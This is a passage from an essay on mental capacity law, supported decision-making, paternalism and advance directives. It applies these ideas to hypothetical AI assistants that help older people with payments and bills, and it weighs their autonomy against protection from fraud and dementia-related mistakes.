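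Another reply is that capacity tests also protect people from interference. Chambers' *Re W* describes a 2025 case about a woman with a learning disability who wanted to be free to marry and have sexual relationships. The court found that she had capacity to decide, although she was vulnerable and would need support. Even when someone lacks capacity, their wishes can prevail. In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v B* (2015), a judge refused to let doctors amputate the infected foot of a man who lacked capacity but firmly opposed the operation, even though he would probably die without it.

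The charge of discrimination is harder to answer. The condition about impairment singles out disabled people. England could remove it and apply the same test to everyone, but then courts could also overrule people who are merely infatuated or bad with money.

Ireland has tried to combine the two approaches. Under its Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015, people can appoint an assistant to help them decide or a co-decision-maker to decide jointly with them, and a court can appoint a representative to decide for them if necessary. In 2026 the Irish Supreme Court found that a lower court had misapplied the Act's principles when it appointed a representative for a young woman, and the application will be heard again (Irish Legal News, *Supreme Court*). Ireland has also told the UN that it will keep substitute decision-making where "necessary" (The Irish Times, *Ireland will retain substitute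 decision-making for disabled people when ‘necessary’, UN told*, 2026).

### Does supported decision-making work?

Kohn, Blumenthal and Campbell's *Supported Decision-Making* (2013) found very little research on whether people in these arrangements make their own decisions or their supporters effectively decide for them. The evidence for particular kinds of help is better. Wong and colleagues (2000) asked people with dementia, learning disabilities or schizophrenia to decide about a blood test. Some who couldn't make the decision at first could make it when the researchers presented the information in smaller parts.

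Murphy and Oliver (2013) tested Talking Mats, a set of picture cards that people sort to show what they think, with 18 people with dementia and their family carers. Both groups felt more involved in discussions about daily life when they used the cards. However, the study did not show that the cards led to decisions that better matched what people wanted.

The second principle of the English Act also requires support. A capacity assessment therefore measures what the person can decide with suitable help, whereas a tutor is meant to measure what students can do without hints. *Towards a ‘Social Model’ of Mental Capacity for Social Work* (Brown, 2024) goes further and describes capacity as a property of a person's relationships.

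If the supporter is an AI assistant that tells George sending money to strangers is dangerous and then asks what he wants, his answer may only repeat its advice. The assistant should present the facts neutrally, ask him to explain the plan in his own words, and later ask again what he wants, using different wording. If his answer changes with the wording, it is poor evidence of what he wants.

### Soft and hard paternalism

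Paternalism means interfering with a person's choice, without their consent, for their own good. In *Harm to Self* (1986), the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished soft from hard paternalism. Soft paternalism interferes only with choices that are not voluntary or informed enough, for instance because the person is confused, misled or under pressure. Hard paternalism also overrides choices that are voluntary and informed.

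Feinberg defended the soft form and rejected the hard one. In a standard example from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to cross a bridge without knowing it is unsafe. A bystander may hold him back long enough to warn him, because he presumably doesn't want to fall into the river. If he still wants to cross once he understands the danger, the bystander should let him. Feinberg also required a choice to be more clearly voluntary if the possible harm is severe or irreversible.

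| Position | Capable but unwise choice | Choice the person can't understand or weigh | Choice made under deception or pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Act | Respect it | Decide in the person's best interests | Mostly a matter for other laws |
| General Comment No. 1 | Respect it | Support the person and follow their will and preferences | Protect everyone equally from fraud and undue influence |
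| Soft paternalism | Respect it | May interfere | May interfere |
| Hard paternalism | May override it | May override it | May override it |

The English Act is a narrow form of soft paternalism because it covers only choices affected by an impairment. Other laws can protect people from pressure. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Coercive control, capacity and the resolution of an ethical dilemma* describes a woman, known as BU, who lacked capacity to manage her money and had a controlling companion. According to Mills & Reeve, a law firm, the judge found that she had capacity to marry but used separate High Court powers to bar her from entering a civil partnership with him. This was also soft paternalism if his control made her choice involuntary, but hard paternalism if the judge was wrong about that.

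The UN committee rejects soft paternalism when it depends on a capacity test. But it accepts safeguards against undue influence, so its position would not require a bank or an assistant to help a fraudster.

### George's savings

The same instruction to send £20,000 could come from three quite different situations:

- **Unwise but capable:** George knows that the gift is a third of his savings and that he may never hear from Diane again. He has been lonely since his wife died, and says that helping someone matters more to him than leaving money to his nephews.
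- **Incapable:** George thinks that the bank will replace the money on Friday. He agrees when the assistant corrects him, but his plan still depends on getting it back, even after several simple explanations on different days.
- **Misled or under pressure:** George understands the sum and the risk, but Diane has invented a medical emergency and told him not to speak to his family.

The understanding required also depends on the size of the gift. In *Re Beaney* (1978), an English judge held that a low degree of understanding is enough for a trivial gift, but that giving away one's only valuable asset requires as much understanding as making a will. George might therefore have capacity to send Diane £50 but not £20,000.

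An unwise decision can be a reason to look into someone's capacity, but it doesn't prove they lack it. The official code of practice for the Act gives as examples decisions that are out of character or expose the person to serious harm. A case may involve both generosity and abuse. In *Richard John Shearing v PG & Anor*, published by The National Archives, a judge considered payments from a man with cognitive difficulties to people he knew. The judge found that the recipients had given false accounts of why they received his money, but that some payments might have begun as generosity while he still had capacity.

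Intervention can also hurt. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2024) quotes an Australian tribunal's finding that a woman got "some actual joy" from her contact with scammers and would suffer if she lost it. Blocking George's payment would protect his savings, but he would still be lonely, and he might look for a way to pay Diane that the assistant can't see.

The assistant could respond in these ways, from least to most restrictive:

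1. Repeat the instruction back to him and send the money.
2. Show him what he would have left, explain the risk and ask him to describe the plan in his own words.
3. Suggest a smaller amount, a written loan or waiting until tomorrow.
4. Suggest that he talk to someone he trusts, or offer to arrange a call.
5. Tell a contact he has already authorised, and let him know.
6. Delay this one payment briefly while someone checks for fraud or doubts about his capacity.
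7. Decline to send it, but leave him free to use the bank himself.
8. Report specific signs of abuse to the bank or the council's adult safeguarding team.
9. Leave the decision to someone with legal authority over his money.

The second, third and fourth responses are reasonable in all three situations, because George can ignore them and his answers may help to show which situation he is in. If he proves capable and nobody has deceived or pressured him, the assistant should send the money. A brief delay fits Feinberg's account, because it gives someone time to find out whether the choice is voluntary. Since October 2024, British banks have had a similar power to delay a payment by up to a further 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

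The seventh response is more restrictive than it looks, because refusing to send the money blocks the payment if George can no longer use online banking without the assistant. The assistant would then need to help him reach the bank. Otherwise, he would lose control of his money without any legal decision that he lacked capacity.

Taking over George's account requires legal authority. The Act gives some protection to carers who act in the best interests of someone they reasonably believe lacks capacity, but it doesn't give them general control of the person's money. Even close relatives usually need a power of attorney, which George would have to sign while he still had capacity, or an appointment by the Court of Protection. An assistant's estimate that he has dementia gives nobody this authority, and such estimates produce many false alarms.

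### AI law and professional guidance

The EU's AI Act covers a different danger, an AI system that takes advantage of people like George. Article 5 prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if their purpose or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of AI that targets older people with deceptive offers or scams that exploit reduced cognitive capacity. The ban has applied since February 2025, and companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

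The ban applies whether or not the victim has mental capacity. If Diane were a chatbot designed to get money from lonely older people, the ban would clearly cover her. George's own assistant could also break the law if it earned commission on financial products and learned to offer them when he was most confused. But an assistant that simply carried out his instruction to pay a human fraudster would probably not be exploiting him. The ban forbids developers to abuse a user's vulnerability, but it does not set out when an assistant should protect the user from someone else.

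Professional guidance on capacity is written mainly for human assessors. In September 2026 the British Psychological Society published advice for psychologists on assessing whether people can manage their finances, according to TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *Mental Capacity Advisory Group Guidance on assessing mental capacity* (2026). 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Guidance Note* (2026) explains to social workers and clinical staff what information a person needs to understand for different kinds of decision. The Act's official code of practice dates from 2007, long before current AI assistants, and the government has never updated it, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated*.

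Professionals already use AI without common rules. *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work*, a report on practice in England, found that some employers encourage staff to use generative AI and give them guidance, but that practice varies. For now, an assistant could help most by keeping a record for a human assessor, if George agrees. The record would include the explanations the assistant gave him, his answers in his own words, the time of day and whether anyone else was present. A score alone would leave out most of what the assessor needs to know, including whether George had the help he was entitled to before anyone judged him unable to decide.

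## Deciding in advance how much help to accept later

Many disputes about capacity would be easier to resolve if the person had said beforehand what help they would accept. Someone with early dementia can often still do this, although it is hard to have an opinion about a monitoring device they have never used. *Advance Planning for Technology Use in Dementia Care* (Berridge, Turner and colleagues, 2022) describes Let's Talk Tech, a web application that guides a person with mild Alzheimer's disease and a care partner through the decision.

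### Planning for technology with Let's Talk Tech

The two people use the application together, without a professional. Its four modules cover location tracking, activity sensors in the home, web cameras and companion robots. Each module explains what the technology does, describes its main benefits and risks, and prompts the pair to discuss it. The person with dementia then records whether they would accept it, accept it on certain conditions or refuse it. The modules also suggest other kinds of support, so refusing is a real option. At the end, the pair get a summary they can change later.

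The team invited 110 people with mild Alzheimer's disease. Of these, 33 enrolled with a care partner, nearly always a spouse, and 29 pairs finished, completing every module. Most people found the tool helpful and balanced. About half the pairs felt some discomfort, for example because the conversation raised worries about becoming a burden, but all said it was worth it. Almost all participants were white, and each received $150, so other families might be less willing to finish.

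The researchers asked participants to rate the tool about four days after they used it. By then, four to six of the 29 people with dementia, depending on the question, could not remember it well enough to answer. Someone who forgets the conversation within days may be surprised a year later by a camera they agreed to. Participants from 12 pairs wanted more scenarios about the future, when their preferences might change. But people are bad at predicting how they will feel, and dementia makes it harder to think about imaginary situations.

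In *"Let's Talk Tech" in the Algorithmic Age*, Berridge and Turner (2024) report that preferences varied widely between people and were inconsistent across the four technologies. A person's acceptance of location tracking is therefore a poor guide to their views on cameras. Most participants wanted to know when a device was monitoring them and to be able to pause it.

In *Preliminary Efficacy of Let's Talk Tech* (Berridge, Turner and colleagues, 2023), care partners reported knowing more about the preferences of the person with dementia and feeling better prepared to make decisions after using the tool. But the study had no control group, and several improvements were larger for care partners than for people with dementia, according to a conference abstract on the same pilot (Berridge, Turner and Liu, 2022). A randomized comparison would be more informative. Clinical Trials Finder's *The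 "Let's Talk Tech" Tool to Support Decision Making About Technology Use* describes a trial that began in February 2025, with 240 participants and a control group that doesn't use the tool. It follows participants for only three months, too short to show whether families will respect the recorded preferences as dementia progresses.

### Binding one's later self

A record like this is a form of advance directive, in which people leave instructions or name someone to decide for them when they no longer can. In a Ulysses arrangement, the person also asks others to overrule their later objections. It is named after Homer's Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas for release while the Sirens sang.

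In psychiatry, these arrangements are also called self-binding directives. People use them to consent in advance to hospital admission or treatment that they expect to refuse in a crisis. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that a representative of the treatment team signs too, and that the person cannot revoke the directive in the circumstances it covers. Dutch law has provided for them since 2008, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023).

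Psychiatric advance directives in general seem to help. *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* cites two meta-analyses in which these directives and similar plans reduced involuntary admissions by 25% and 23%. These results don't show the effect of binding people against their later objections. Directives remain uncommon, which *Integration of Psychiatric Advance Directives Into the Patient-Accessible Electronic Health Record* (2025) attributes to a lack of help with writing them, reluctance among professionals and difficulty finding them in a crisis. Plans for technology could have the same problem, although clinicians seem interested. In *Sharing Patient Technology Preferences With Dementia Care Networks*, Berridge, Turner and colleagues (2025) report that 30 of 32 clinicians wanted to see their patients' preferences.

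Many people with bipolar disorder support committing in advance to treatment they may refuse when ill. In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) surveyed 932 people with the condition, and 77% thought such directives were a good idea. Among the 463 supporters whose reasons the team analysed, 89% said illness distorted their thinking. One wrote that giving staff permission to detain them "gives back the power to me". Of the 65 opponents who gave reasons, 40% said their thinking when ill could still be valid, and half had practical worries, such as a directive going out of date.

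The true level of support may be lower than 77%. Only about 6% of the people on the charity's mailing list completed the survey, and the question began by saying that some people think such a statement is a good idea.

Unlike dementia, episodes of bipolar disorder end, so people can learn from one what they want in the next and rewrite a directive that served them badly. Ellen has never had dementia before, and she won't recover from Alzheimer's disease and judge whether her agreement was right. The survey is therefore weak evidence for binding people with dementia to earlier agreements, perhaps for the rest of their lives.

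### Whose wishes should count

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, defends following a person's earlier wishes. He first asks why we let competent people make bad choices. The reason can't simply be that people know their own interests best, because we also let people smoke who think they would be better off stopping. His argument then runs as follows:

1. Autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by their own values.
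2. People with serious dementia have lost the general ability to do this, so their present choices no longer carry the authority of autonomy.
3. When competent people decide how others should treat them if they develop dementia, they are shaping their lives as a whole.
4. Others should therefore respect that decision unless the person changed it while still competent.

Dworkin illustrates this with a Jehovah's Witness who has formally refused blood transfusions. If the man pleads for one while competent, he has changed his mind and doctors should give it, but if he pleads only because an accident has deranged him, his earlier refusal stands. The same reasoning could mean letting a person with dementia die even though they beg to live. Dworkin accepts that this follows from autonomy, though he allows that there may be other reasons to give the treatment.

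The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser thinks decisions should serve the interests people have now. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, she argues that a decision made today can't help the person's past self, because it can affect only the present and future. She also argues that severe dementia may leave so little psychological continuity that the earlier person has no authority over the present one. In *Dworkin on Dementia*, Dresser (1995) concludes that carers should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death if patients can still enjoy their lives.

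Dworkin's best reply is that people can have interests in things they never experience. A sailor may want others to preserve his boat after his death, and it makes sense to do so for his sake. *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall, 2024) gives the example of Mr. Amato, who has Alzheimer's disease and walks around his care home half-undressed. He doesn't mind, but he used to think modesty essential to a dignified life. His children's concern for him is hard to explain if only his present feelings matter. The argument about identity also raises a problem in Ellen's case. If she had become a different person, it would be unclear why the money in her account was still hers.

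In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska disputes Dworkin's second premise. She separates the ability to value things from the ability to act on those values. A woman with moderate Alzheimer's disease may still believe that helping others is good, and feel proud when she does it, but be too confused to organise it. Jaworska argues that such a woman's present values should guide her care and that others should help her act on them. In her view, earlier values take over only when a person can no longer value anything. In later work, she set an even lower bar, the ability to care about something in a lasting way.

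Jaworska's objection to Dworkin is the strongest, because she accepts the importance of autonomy but finds it in many people he would exclude. But Franklin-Hall points out that a person who still holds some values hasn't necessarily reconsidered the ones she has lost. In his example, Ms. Bell happily gives family heirlooms to her neighbours. Keeping them in the family used to mean a lot to her, but when her daughter reminds her of this, she jokes and changes the subject. On Jaworska's view, Ms. Bell's present pleasure in giving settles what is good for her.

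Franklin-Hall would ask whether the woman still understands why she wanted to keep the heirlooms. If she does, she has changed her mind. If she doesn't, her old value still counts, alongside what she cares about now. This seems the most convincing position for everyday decisions, since it doesn't make either set of values irrelevant. However, someone has to judge what she still understands, and doctors often disagree about that even in mild dementia. Franklin-Hall also discusses only what would be good for the woman, and doesn't offer a rule for what her family should do.

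### When Ellen objects

Suppose Ellen gets her diagnosis at 72, while she can still pay most of her bills correctly. She wants to keep paying them herself, but agrees that the assistant may take over if she makes three mistakes in two months, such as missing a bill or paying one twice. At 74 she is getting half of her bills wrong. The assistant takes over, and she objects that she has always paid her own way.

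If she still has the mental capacity to make this decision, she has changed her mind, and the assistant should hand the payments back. Suppose instead that she can't remember which bills she has paid, even with help.

| View | What to ask | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | Can she still run her life in general by her own values? | If so, respect her objection. If not, follow the agreement |
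| Dresser | Which arrangement is better for her from now on? | Hand the payments back if losing them would hurt her more than her mistakes would |
| Jaworska | Does her objection express something she still values? | If so, help her pay her own way. If she can no longer value anything, follow the agreement |
| Franklin-Hall | Does she still understand why she made the agreement? | If so, she has changed her mind. If not, weigh her old reasons with her present values |

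Dworkin might side with Ellen's present self. He asks whether a person can direct their life in general, not whether they can do a particular task, and he thinks people with mild dementia often can. Even if Ellen's dementia were severe, he would want evidence that she had considered her present situation when she made the earlier decision. Her agreement covered mistakes but not what should happen if she objected.

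Some arrangements would satisfy more than one view. Ellen could enter each payment herself, and the assistant could check it before any money moves. If she entered the water bill twice, the assistant would tell her she had already paid it. She would still be paying her bills herself, which would satisfy Jaworska, and she would probably be less upset, which matters to Dresser. The arrangement would also prevent costly mistakes, which was the purpose of the original agreement.

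Alternatively, the assistant could pay for Ellen's housing, electricity and insurance, while she pays for everything else from a separate account with a small balance. If she still objected, the assistant should keep paying the bills that protect her home and her care, because both her earlier reasons and her present interests favour this. Giving her a "pay" button that does nothing might calm her, but it would be wrong because it would deceive her about the thing she cares about.

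Such compromises are easier to make about bills than about the life-and-death decisions that dominate the philosophical debate. Franklin-Hall warns that life-and-death cases can distort people's judgement because they force a choice between two extremes.

### Predicting what someone would have wanted

Most people never write an advance directive, and many directives don't cover the situation that arises, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025). Relatives then have to guess what the patient would want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes a 2014 proposal by Rid and Wendler to help them. Researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds and treatment preferences, then use the answers to estimate what a particular patient would choose.

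One objection is that a decision about Ellen should reflect her own values, not those of other women her age. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) therefore propose predicting a patient's preferences with a language model given extra training on material the patient had produced, such as social media posts. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend the idea again in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. A model trained on years of Ellen's messages might estimate whether she would have wanted the assistant to keep paying her bills.

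Even an accurate prediction would not be a decision by Ellen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates the factual question of what a patient would have chosen from the moral claim that others should act on the answer. Dworkin thinks autonomy doesn't support that claim, because it lets people build their own lives and doesn't let others choose for them whatever seems most consistent with their past. On his view, a prediction could help show what is in Ellen's interests but would not have the authority of a directive.

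*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) poses a dilemma in its title about personalised predictors, which it abbreviates as P4s. Ellen's case shows how this dilemma could arise. If she had often written that she never wanted anyone else to control her money, her daughter could read those messages without a model. If she had written nothing relevant, the model would have to infer her wishes from weaker evidence. The model could still help if the relevant remarks were scattered through thousands of messages, as long as it showed her daughter where to find them.

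The records may also be misleading. If the assistant chose most of Ellen's payments for ten years, her account history reflects the assistant's choices as well as her own. Messages that an AI drafted for her would have the same problem.

A fair test would check whether the model predicts people's choices better than their spouses do, using choices people have made but the model has not seen. Even a good result would mostly show that the model can predict what healthy people say about imagined illness. It would not show what Ellen would want after living with dementia for two years.

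It would be better to use such a model to prepare questions while Ellen can still answer them. If it turned up that she once criticised a cousin for taking over an aunt's bank account, the assistant could ask whether she would feel the same if her daughter took over hers. Her answer would be an actual decision, which Dworkin's view requires.

### Writing the agreement

Ellen should set the conditions herself, with help from someone who doesn't stand to gain from them. A limit of three mistakes in two months is far too low if she has 20 bills in that time and normally gets 80% of them right. She would average four mistakes and reach the limit in about 79% of two-month periods, even if her ability hadn't declined.

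Eight mistakes would be a better limit. At her normal success rate, she would reach it in 3% of periods, but if her success rate fell to 50%, she would reach it in 87%. With six periods a year, the assistant would still have about an 18% chance of taking over unnecessarily within a year. Requiring eight mistakes in each of two consecutive periods would reduce that chance to about 0.5%, but would delay help by at least two months. During the delay, the assistant could check her payments without taking them over. These percentages assume that one mistake doesn't make another more likely.

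The agreement should also record why Ellen made it and what she wants to happen if she later objects. If she wanted to avoid leaving debts to her daughter, any arrangement that prevents debts serves that purpose. She might decide that an objection should end the takeover, or that it should lead to a review while the assistant keeps handling the essential bills.

Ellen should be able to revoke the agreement as long as she has the capacity. After that, her objections should still have some effect. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (2025) describes a Swiss rule that could serve as a model. Doctors must normally follow an advance directive, but not if there is reasonable doubt that it reflects the patient's free will or current wishes, and they must record their reasons for not following it. In Ellen's case, someone she had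 named could review each serious objection and record the decision. The assistant should not judge objections to its own control. Ellen would need to sign a power of attorney as well as the agreement.

Consent needs regular renewal because people change their minds and forget what they agreed to. Reviewing Ellen's agreement every six months would be a reasonable starting point, with an extra review if her health or family circumstances changed. The assistant could play a short recording of her explaining the agreement, then ask what she would like to change. Once she could no longer follow the review, the latest version would remain in effect, but her representative would continue to check how it was affecting her.

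The takeover should also end if she recovers, as she might if the cause of her trouble is treatable. Every few months, the assistant could test her on two months of bills without helping, and begin handing control back if she made no more than five mistakes in 20 bills. She would pass about 80% of the time if she had returned to her old success rate, but only 2% of the time if she was still getting half the bills wrong. Like the geometry tutor's two thresholds, the gap between five and eight mistakes would prevent constant switching. The assistant could first stop checking small payments, then larger ones, and finally return to giving reminders only when she asked for them.
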